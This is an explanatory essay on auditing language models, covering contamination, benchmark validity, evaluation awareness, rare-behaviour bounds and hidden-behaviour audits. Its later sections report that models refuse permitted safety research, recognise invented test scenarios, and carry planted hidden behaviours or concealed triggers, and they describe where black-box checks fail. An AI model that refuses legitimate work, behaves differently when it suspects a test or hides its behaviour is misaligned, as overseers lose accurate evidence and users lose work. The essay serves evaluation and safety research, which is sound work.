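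The researchers could not search the closed models' private training data. They acknowledge that they took other parties' descriptions of the models "at face value", and that to be certain they would need a local model, perhaps one built for the purpose. ChatGPT also seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks after they had tried it in a pilot. The researchers think it very unlikely that their rules reached the tested models this way, but they can't guarantee it. Any auditor who sends private tasks to an endpoint takes a similar risk, because the provider then has a copy.

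### What a date guarantees

If an auditor writes the tasks after the developer has finished training the model, the model can't have trained on them. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) uses this argument for a library cataloguing benchmark of 62,899 documents written by language models. The documents date from November 2025 or later, the embedding models in the main comparison are all older, and Bommarito claims only what this timing can establish.

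Timing rules out direct overlap between the test and the training data. It doesn't remove source bias, such as the tendency of neural search models to rank machine-written text above equivalent human text. Bommarito also doesn't extend the claim to the text-generating models, which came out later and were compared separately. Fresh tests can still be revealing. Bommarito notes that some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k, a new test, than on the older test it was designed to match.

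Creating the box task's instances after the model's training cutoff guarantees that they are new, but the model may still have trained on the template, the generator or thousands of close variants. The auditor also needs a reliable cutoff date, and with only endpoint access usually has to trust the one the provider states.

### Passes and failures compared

When a model passes, something other than the ability being tested may have produced the answers, so the auditor removes whatever might be familiar to the model and looks for shortcuts. The auditor does the opposite after a failure, giving the model more help in case something kept it from using an ability it has.

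A pass can show that a model is able to do something. A few exact translations are enough to show that a model can follow some complicated new rules, even if it usually gets them wrong. Showing that it follows them reliably requires measuring its success rate over many instances. No number of failures can show as firmly that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt may still work.

Failures can be more informative than passes for judging broader claims. If a model passes when the task is about boxes but fails when it is about managers, and other models do equally well on both, the auditor has good reason to doubt that the model can follow references in general. Familiar material doesn't always help, though, as the simplified versions of famous puzzles showed.

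Whether the model memorized its answer or worked it out matters less when the auditor is testing for a dangerous ability, because a working attack recited from memory helps a malicious user just as much. A single verified pass may therefore be enough to justify a warning. But a developer who cites a pass as evidence of general competence still has to show that the model also passes with new wording and on new task families.

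## Do results on synthetic tasks carry over to real use?

A model may follow references correctly in synthetic tasks about boxes, couriers and staff lists and still fail to trace the delivery firm's parcels. The firm's records contain misspelled depot names and missing handovers, which none of those tasks include. Before relying on the audit, the firm needs to know whether the tasks measure the ability to follow references (construct validity) and whether a model's score predicts how well it traces parcels (criterion validity).

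The 2023 test with 500 prime numbers had very little construct validity because the score mostly reflected which answer GPT-4 tended to give, not whether it could check if a number was prime.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) illustrates criterion validity with the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. This makes sense only if models with higher reasoning scores are also better at filling in tax forms.

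A test can have one kind of validity without the other. A spelling test might predict performance on tax forms fairly well because strong models tend to do better at both. The box task might measure reference-following perfectly but predict little about parcels if most parcel errors come from misspelled names.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers deal with construct validity in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 specialists then kept the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark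 was meant to measure, where its items came from, how it was scored and what its designers claimed.

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 22 per cent didn't define what they were measuring, and almost half of the definitions given were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5 per cent used only constructed ones. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 per cent compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

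These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also covers what the papers report, which can differ from how good the benchmarks are. A benchmark may measure its target well even if its designers never argued that it does.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

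1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If the answer format or general knowledge also affects the score, test those separately.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, for example by random sampling.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused dataset, and compare the new results with the old ones.
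5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, and check whether something other than the phenomenon caused them.
8. Justify the choice of tasks and scoring, and connect them to real applications.

A generator makes some of these recommendations easy to follow, but the third is harder than it looks, because the generator samples at random only within a range the designer chose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark built from AIME problems wouldn't predict how models perform on larger numbers, and a generator's default settings can introduce the same bias.

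They also apply their checklist to GSM8K, which they consider generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument from anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning. An auditor needs a similar argument to describe the box task as a test of reasoning rather than of following references.

### How can anyone show what a test measures?

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test measures something that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning. Freiesleben compares three positions. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane hold that validity concerns the conclusions people draw from a score, and that each step from the score to a conclusion needs support. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined an attribute by its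 place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other attributes and to what can be observed. A tester then checks whether the scores show those relations.

Freiesleben thinks the network approach suits language models best. On Borsboom's view, researchers would have to find something inside a model that is its reasoning ability, and so far they have mostly isolated narrow mechanisms, such as one for addition. Messick and Kane's approach requires testers to justify their conclusions but gives them little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

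To build a network for reasoning, a researcher first lists the narrow tasks that make it up, such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and predicts how reasoning relates to other abilities. For instance, models that reason well should tend to have good working memory but needn't do better on tests of emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a test for each task and checks that independent tests of the same task agree. Finally, the researcher runs all the tests on many models, combines the task scores into a reasoning score, and checks whether that score correlates with other abilities as predicted.

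When the tests and the network disagree, either could be wrong, and there is no rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. Borsboom objects more fundamentally that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben accepts that correlations can't establish a cause, but replies that a real causal structure would produce them, so the absence of the expected correlations counts against a test on either view.

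The researcher also needs a source for the network. Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. He acknowledges that the theory may need changes for language models. Kearns (2026), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, rejects this starting point because language models, unlike human test-takers, improve predictably with size and may have seen the test in training. Kearns would instead derive the abilities from the models' own scores.

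The usual tool for this is factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities:

> B = LF + E

Here B contains every model's score on every test, F contains the models' abilities, and L gives the weight of each ability in each test. E is the part of a score specific to one test, such as an effect of its phrasing. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" changes this by letting the abilities in F depend on the logarithm of the language model's size, and by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line as ability grows.

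Kearns fitted several versions of a new statistical model to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 groups of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant ability accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the question groups had in common, and it rose with language model size. Kearns concludes that this general ability is largely a proxy for size. In the new statistical model, the three main abilities accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

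The results only partly support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced almost the same three abilities, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to have removed the dominant ability. Allowing for size lowered the average correlation between the groups of questions only from 0.64 to 0.48, so some models are generally better than others for reasons besides their size.

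Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a group of questions left out of the fitting. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on scaling laws, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single group of questions. The thesis offers a reasonable way to study construct validity, but it doesn't yet show that this approach predicts scores better than the scaling-law method.

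Without settling the dispute, an auditor can apply the basic idea to the box task by testing a range of models on it, on another test of reference-following, and on something that shouldn't depend on that ability, such as recalling facts. If box scores agree no better with the other reference-following scores than with the fact-recall scores, they probably reflect general ability more than reference-following.

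### Long texts, synthetic and realistic

Developers often test whether a model can use a long text by hiding a sentence, the "needle", among unrelated essays and asking the model to find it. A program can produce such tests at any length and put the needle anywhere. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared these tests with more realistic work, such as answering questions about a novel or summarising legal documents.

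One study calculated rank correlations between synthetic and realistic tasks for 35 instruction-tuned models, using texts of roughly 130,000 tokens. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both kinds of task. Even a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong in many fields, allows plenty of reversals between models that are close together.

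The scores of six models, all out of 100, show how misleading the needle test can be. Re-ranking means ordering search results by relevance, and the last column is for answering questions with citations to the passages provided.

| Model | Needle | Questions on retrieved passages | Re-ranking | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
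| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Five of the six models found every needle, but their citation scores ranged from 2.4 to 44.3. The sixth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found only about a third of the needles but was the best of the six at re-ranking. It also scored 91 on a set of harder retrieval tasks at the same length, so it could evidently find information in long texts, and something else about the needle test must have caused its failures.

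Most models scored either nearly 100 or nearly zero on the needle test, so it could hardly separate them. Yen and colleagues found that a synthetic task with similar, misleading needles around the real one separated the models better and was a better predictor of realistic performance. The best predictor was answering questions from retrieved passages, where the wrong passages are also relevant. This suggests an auditor can make a synthetic task more predictive by adding plausible distractions. For the box task, these could be notes about other parcels with similar names.

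Yen and colleagues chose the synthetic tasks for their own benchmark partly because those tasks correlated well with the realistic ones, so the correlations may be lower for models outside the study. Scores on the realistic tasks also didn't correlate closely with one another; scores for learning a new task from many examples, for instance, correlated poorly with those in most other categories. No single test could have predicted them all, so an auditor has to specify which real use a score is supposed to predict.

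Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limits in *CoPE*, where they trained three versions of Llama-3-8B that differed only in how they encoded each token's position. On texts of up to 64,000 tokens, all three scored between 97 and 100 per cent on the needle test, but on summaries of texts of that length they scored 30.9, 11.1 and 6.9. Every version scored low on another synthetic task, at about 35 per cent for almost every length, so that task did not separate them either.

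This comparison involves only one small model. The needle test separated its versions at 256,000 tokens, where they scored 78.5, 60.5 and 57.0, but it was too easy at shorter lengths. When all models get nearly full marks, their scores can't predict differences in anything else. An auditor should check the spread of scores before drawing conclusions from a weak correlation, and use the generator to make the tasks harder if necessary.

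### A stricter test of prediction

A correlation across models is stronger evidence if it also holds for models that played no part in finding it. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, designed a study around this to test whether scores on four well-known tests of common sense, and on revised versions of them, predict performance on eight other tasks. These tasks included recognising sarcasm, tracking a character's false beliefs, and judging whether events in a story are physically possible. Not all of the tests are synthetic, so the numbers don't apply directly to generated tasks, but an auditor could copy the design.

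They tested 23 open-weight models from six families, such as Llama and Qwen, and analysed the scores in three steps:

1. They calculated the rank correlation between each commonsense test and each of the eight tasks.
2. They recalculated it after removing the effects of model size, model family, and scores on three control tests of grammar, mathematics and science.
3. They fitted a prediction rule to five families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, repeating this until every family had been left out once. They then compared its accuracy with that of a rule that used only model size and the control tests.

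Leaving out whole model families is important because models in a family share much of their training data and design. If some Llama models are used to fit the rule and others to test it, the rule can look accurate just because it fits traits that Llama models share. The comparison with the control tests shows whether the commonsense scores provide any information beyond a model's general strength.

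In the first step, the clearest positive correlations were with the false-belief and physical-story tasks. None of the correlations remained significant after the second step, but with only 23 models and so many controls, the analysis could easily have missed real ones. In the third step, Gevers and Daelemans measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for worse ones. Adding commonsense scores raised R² from about −0.28 to 0.48 for false beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for physical stories. For sarcasm and for recognising emotions and attitudes, R² stayed negative whichever scores they used.

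Most of the repaired tests ranked the models in much the same order as the originals and were no better at predicting performance on downstream tasks. One rewritten test predicted false-belief scores much less well than its original, with the correlation falling from 0.88 to 0.35. Matching a test to a task by subject didn't help either, because matched pairs correlated less overall than mismatched ones. A firm choosing a model by these tests would have done poorly, since models moved an average of six places in the rankings between a commonsense test and a downstream task.

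Some of the weak results may come from noisy measurements. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and this noise weakens any correlation. All eight tasks were also tests rather than real work, and Gevers and Daelemans scored them by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which can misrepresent instruction-tuned models. An auditor who copies the design should use a larger sample of real work and grade the models' written replies.

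### Why high correlations are easy to get

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three psychological tests for language models. The model has to identify the missing piece of a visual pattern in the first, search for tokens hidden in boxes in the second, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning in the third. Across ten models, the average score on this battery, NeuroCognition, correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The researchers say this validates the battery as a "robust predictor" of general capability.

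With ten models, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.97. More importantly, almost any test might have done as well, because models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. In the researchers' own analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, a single general factor explained 75 per cent of the variance.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each benchmark score, put on a standard scale, is

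> score = λg + e

where g is the model's general strength, λ is how closely the benchmark follows it, and e is everything peculiar to that benchmark. If g explains 75 per cent of the variance in every benchmark, λ is √0.75, or about 0.87. Two such benchmarks will have a correlation of λ², or 0.75, even if they share nothing except g. Averaging 11 benchmarks cancels out most of their peculiarities, so the average has a correlation of about 0.98 with g. One more ordinary benchmark would then be expected to have a correlation of 0.87 × 0.98, or about 0.85, with that average.

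The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all benchmarks measure g equally well, but it shows that a twelfth ordinary benchmark on any subject would achieve about 0.86. The box task would probably correlate well with parcel tracing for the same reason, especially if the auditor tested a mixture of very weak and very strong models.

More specific predictions are harder to get right. Haznitrama and colleagues paired each of their tests with an existing benchmark that is supposed to need the same ability. The token search had a correlation of 0.43 with answering questions about long passages, and the card sorting had a correlation of 0.24 with switching between tasks. Neither was statistically significant. The visual patterns test had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract puzzles, but almost none with the general average. This is the most interesting of the three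 results because general strength can't easily explain it, but it rests on only six models, and its interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99.

The token search also shows how the name of a human test can mislead. People have to remember which boxes they have opened, but the models received a full history of their moves. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the memory part of the task, but argue that it still tests how well a model updates and uses information. The 11 people who took the test found that remembering was the hard part, so a model's score on this version can't be interpreted in the same way as a person's score on the original.

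### Tendencies and invented scenarios

Auditors also test a model's tendencies, meaning what it does when it has a choice rather than what it is able to do. They might test whether it deceives its user or goes beyond its instructions. The choices that matter most are often rare or dangerous in real life, so auditors invent situations that present them. For example, a model might play an office assistant who finds an embarrassing email and could misuse it.

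A model that identifies a box question as a test will usually still try to answer it. But if it identifies the office as invented, it may behave better than it would in a real one, and a clean result would then be weak evidence about real use. It could also behave worse, if it responds as if the scenario were a story in which nobody can get hurt.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two ways. Unprompted evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions in its reasoning or replies, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Prompted evaluation awareness is how well the model can tell tests from real use when asked. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low unprompted rate is weak evidence that it took the test for real use. A high prompted score shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but it may not have done so during the test.

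### The AI Security Institute's comparison with real use

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a case study that measured both, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario gave the model a research task that it could quietly do badly. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research would change the model itself or a different one.

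Souly and colleagues used Petri, an open-source program in which another language model plays the user and makes up the output of every tool. The scenarios often looked fake because, for example, the tools were suspiciously convenient. The researchers therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to its model, and built an imitation of Claude Code with the same kinds of tools and instructions.

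To find out how realistic the imitation was, they needed real sessions to compare it with, and they used their own colleagues' work with Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each real session, and the imitation then ran the same tasks with a simulated user. This gave them three sets of transcripts:

- real tasks in the real environment
- the same real tasks in the imitation
- the invented sabotage scenarios in the imitation

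Comparing the first two sets tests only the effect of the environment, because the tasks are the same. Comparing the first and third shows whether the invented tasks also reveal that the model is being tested. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They also loaded single transcripts into a model's context, as if the model had just taken part in them, and asked whether it had been in an evaluation.

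On the real tasks, the models could hardly tell the imitation from actual use. The early Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 62 per cent of pairs, where guessing would score 50, and most of the others scored below that baseline. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the imitation less test-like than the original Petri in 74 per cent of pairs. But the Claude models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and often pointed out that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. The researchers didn't run this comparison on GPT-5.

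The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 per cent of cases, respectively. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so its result isn't comparable. The model running the scenario could also go back and try another approach when the tested model became suspicious. Souly and colleagues therefore reported some results for the final attempt and others averaged over all attempts. The tested model tends to show less suspicion in the final attempt, because the model running the scenario can abandon attempts that made it suspicious.

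The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and judged all of those to be false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example when it aimed to make models less inclined to preserve themselves. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice during the institute's own work, when researchers asked for help with real tasks. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that this tendency exists outside the invented scenarios. The study has no comparable real-world evidence about sabotage.

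The realism check also has limits. Its real sessions came from one organisation whose staff test AI models, so some of their work may look more like an evaluation than an ordinary company's would. Souly and colleagues argue that a suspicious-looking task isn't necessarily a problem, because a model given the same high-stakes task in real use might be just as suspicious. Their argument is reasonable if such tasks look the same in both settings, but nobody had real examples to compare. Souly and colleagues also expect more capable models to recognise these scenarios more easily, so each new model needs its own check.

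### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The institute's figures show how often models recognised a test, but not whether recognising it changed their behaviour. Souly and colleagues note that models often mentioned a possible test and then carried on as if the situation were real. They also had no confirmed cases of sabotage, so they couldn't check whether sabotage was more common when the model didn't seem to suspect a test.

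Even when a behaviour occurs, comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't can mislead. An outrageous request may make a model suspicious and also make it refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal. An auditor can do better by running each scenario in two versions with the same task and temptation, adding a giveaway, such as an obviously fake email address, to only one. If the model oversteps in 8 per cent of the realistic versions and 2 per cent of the others, the giveaway has changed its behaviour.

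The auditor should also confirm that the giveaway changed how often the model recognised the test. If it didn't, or if the model recognised nearly all the scenarios in both versions, equal rates of overstepping don't show whether recognition affects overstepping.

### When can an auditor carry a result over?

The delivery firm would get the most direct evidence by testing the model on real tasks. It could ask the model to trace 200 past parcels whose final depots it knows, with the same settings and grading as in the box task. If the model gets 180 right, its accuracy on similar records is 90 per cent, give or take about four points. The firm can make this estimate without knowing whether results on the two tasks are correlated.

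Such a sample also gives an estimate of each model's accuracy in real use, which a ranking can't. Three models might score 90, 95 and 99 per cent on the boxes and 40, 45 and 50 per cent on the parcels. The rank correlation would be perfect, but a firm that expected 99 per cent accuracy from the best model would find it wrong about half the parcels.

The synthetic tasks are still useful because 200 old records may include only a handful of long routes, while a generator can produce thousands. The auditor can make the box task more realistic by adding features of real records one at a time, such as misspelled names, missing notes and several parcels in the same list. If the model makes the same kinds of errors on the modified boxes as on real records of similar length, the auditor has good grounds for using the boxes to estimate its accuracy on routes too rare to sample. If the errors differ,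 the boxes still lack some feature of real records that affects the model's errors.

The firm can then test the prediction against data from actual use. During a trial period, its staff could check a random sample of the model's answers and compare the error rate with the auditor's estimate. Checking only the parcels that customers complain about would miss errors that nobody reported. The firm should also repeat the check when its records or the model change, because the original comparison did not cover the new versions.

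Outside auditors often lack such data, since providers rarely share their customers' conversations. The AI Security Institute used its own staff's sessions instead, and a firm that hires an auditor could share its logs with private details removed.

For a tendency like sabotage, there may be no real cases to compare with the synthetic ones. An auditor can instead start with a real task and gradually turn it into the invented scenario by raising the stakes, then adding a motive, and finally adding an opportunity to do harm unnoticed. At each step, the auditor measures the model's behaviour and how often it recognises a test. If recognition stays low throughout, the model's behaviour in the final scenario is reasonable evidence of how it would behave in similar real situations. If recognition rises sharply when the stakes go up, good behaviour from then on may only show how the model acts when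 it thinks it is being tested.

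## Can a fixed set of probes show that a behaviour is absent?

The delivery firm may want assurance that the model never names a depot that doesn't exist. Suppose an auditor runs 300 box probes and the model never names a box that isn't in the prompt. The auditor should work out how common the behaviour could be and still fail to appear in 300 probes, because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply certainty.

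If the behaviour has probability p on each probe, independently of the others, then n clean probes in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 probes find no instance of a behaviour, its true rate could still be 1 per cent. Statisticians call the formula behind this estimate the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30.

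The last two columns of the table show how likely a set of random probes is to include at least one case of a rarer behaviour.

| Clean probes | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically certain | 95% |

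A set of 300 probes would have a 97 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses. A service that answers a million requests a day would produce that behaviour about 100 times daily.

The upper bound also depends on how reliably the auditor detects the behaviour. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical evidence, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the auditor's verifier notices only half of the invented boxes, the upper bound doubles to 2 per cent. Clustering can raise it more. If the 300 probes come from ten templates and the behaviour depends entirely on the template, the auditor has only ten independent observations, and the exact upper bound is 26 per cent.

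### Which inputs does the bound cover?

The rule of three bounds the behaviour's rate in the population from which the auditor drew the probes. It bounds the rate in real use only if the auditor drew them at random from the inputs the model will receive there. A generator doesn't sample from those inputs, because its designer chose the range of settings and how often each one comes up.

Suppose nine-tenths of the firm's requests resemble the box probes, and the other tenth have a missing handover, which the generator never produces. The 300 clean probes limit the rate to 1 per cent in the first group but put no limit on the second, where the model might invent a depot every time. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per cent. Another 100,000 clean probes from the same generator would lower that figure only to just above 10 per cent, whereas a random sample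 of 300 past requests would include about 30 with a missing handover.

Even a sample from the right population is tiny compared with the use a popular model gets. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a small sample by estimating the probability, p, that each prompt produces the behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply in one reply out of 500. They call p the prompt's elicitation probability and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that these points form a nearly straight line, which they extend to predict the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

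One forecasting method used a sample of 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to predict the risk among 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. That is a wide margin, but simply counting failures in the same 900 prompts might have found none. Across all the sample sizes tested, the method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt about a third of the time.

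An outside auditor would need many requests to use the method. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires token probabilities. If the endpoint returns only text, the auditor has to estimate each elicitation probability by sampling repeatedly, and 1,000 prompts with 100 replies each take 100,000 requests. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. It can therefore estimate behaviour on more prompts of the same kind, but it can't reveal that the sample lacks handovers.

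### What if the tests never meet the trigger?

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an auditor can be when the inputs that matter are rare in testing and common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested almost entirely on clear roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Srivastava uses "triggers" to mean the inputs that cause the bad behaviour. They have probability ε in testing and a larger probability δ in real use. L is the difference in expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between triggers and other inputs.

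The argument compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. If the auditor runs m random tests, the chance that none contains a trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case the two models give the same replies, and any estimate of risk the auditor reports must be wrong for at least one of them. From this, Srivastava derives a minimum for the expected error in the worse of the two cases:

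> expected error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and one in five real inputs, and L = 1, the expected error after 300 tests is at least 4.9 percentage points, almost the same as the five points before any testing. The auditor can expect to meet only mε = 0.03 triggers in those tests, and learns very little from further tests while mε stays small. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting a trigger, the auditor needs about 3/ε tests, which is the rule of three solved for the number of tests. For ε = 0.001, Srivastava puts the number at 2,996.

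Srivastava shows that choosing each question in light of earlier answers need not work better than fixing them all in advance. He scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so a clean answer to one question reveals nothing about where they are. Each new question then has the same probability ε of hitting a trigger, and m questions find one with probability at most mε, however the auditor chooses them.

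The result has limited practical consequences because triggers scattered at random are also rare in real use. The minimum error in this case is (εL/4) × (1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points with the same figures. The result shows that no strategy finds a rare, patternless trigger quickly, but not that an adaptive auditor will miss a behaviour that users meet every day. To reach that stronger conclusion, Srivastava has to assume that the deployment environment contains information the auditor can't obtain.

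Both results concern worst-case models. Srivastava assumes that the unsafe model gives no sign of its condition on inputs that don't trigger it, and acknowledges that ordinary trained models may differ. A model that treats one group of customers badly will often treat similar groups a little worse too, and an adaptive auditor can follow that up. The auditor also controls ε for any condition they think of. If they suspect that missing handovers trigger the behaviour, they can have the generator put one in half the probes, which raises ε to 0.5. The theorem matters most for conditions that nobody thought to vary and for models that recognise tests, since every probe given to such a model lacks whatever distinguishes real use.

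Access to a model's internals changes the problem. Suppose a detector can read from the activations whether the model has entered its triggered state. The auditor no longer has to provoke the behaviour but does need to know how accurate the detector is. If it flags a share q of real inputs, the true share of triggers is

> (q − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the detection rate is 85 per cent, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent and 12 per cent of inputs are flagged, then about 8.8 per cent of inputs are triggers. But the auditor needs examples of the triggered state to measure the detection rate, and nobody has such examples for an undiscovered behaviour.

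Srivastava's method also needs a sample of real inputs, which may be more useful to the auditor than the model's internals. If one real input in five is a trigger, a random 14 have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one, and the auditor could just read the model's replies. The detector is more useful when the harm doesn't show in the reply, as when a model deliberately writes slightly worse code. Srivastava gives a sample size that should suffice for estimating the risk with this method, but the derivation counts every test input as evidence about behaviour on triggers, and the tests contain almost no triggers.

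### Eleven tests that amount to three

Coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations the probes include. The number of probes is a poor measure of it, and the number of separately named tests can be almost as misleading. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of it relied on eleven tests of situational awareness, which is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. The model's failures on these tests were meant to show that it lacked this ability.

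Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that nine of the eleven tests all checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The other two each tested something different, so Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

When many models have taken the tests, an auditor can use the scores to find tests that overlap, because scores on tests of the same ability tend to rise and fall together. This doesn't work if every model fails every test, or if every model passes every test. The auditor then has to read the tests and ask, for each one, what kind of model would fail it but pass all the others. If nobody can describe such a model, the test probably adds little.

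Listing the conditions that might matter also helps. Suppose a behaviour could depend on the language, tone and length of the request, the number of parcels, and the type of fault in the records, with four settings for each. There are 1,024 combinations, but 16 carefully chosen ones can include every possible pair of settings from different conditions. Testing those 16 would expose a behaviour that a particular pair of settings reliably triggers. They would include only a quarter of the three-way combinations, so they could miss a behaviour that requires three particular settings. The list also doesn't help if the behaviour depends on a condition missing from it, such as the day of the week.

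### An experiment with known answers

When an ordinary audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the behaviour is absent or the audit missed it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety.

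Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described the model as having it. The researchers then trained each model, by one of two methods, not to admit the behaviour when asked. They used every combination of these methods for each of fourteen behaviours, which produced 56 models.

The auditor was a language model agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question the target over many turns, sometimes with an additional tool, until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then had to name ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if a grading model judged any of them correct. The agent made 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

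The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9 per cent when its additional tool was a set of transcripts from Petri, the program in which a language model plays the user. Petri had run its 106 default scenarios with each target, and the agent could read the 50 conversations that a judge had rated most concerning or bizarre.

The overall difference is small, but it conceals large and opposite differences for particular behaviours. Each behaviour had four models and therefore 64 runs:

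| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and default-scenario transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information that could help users harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

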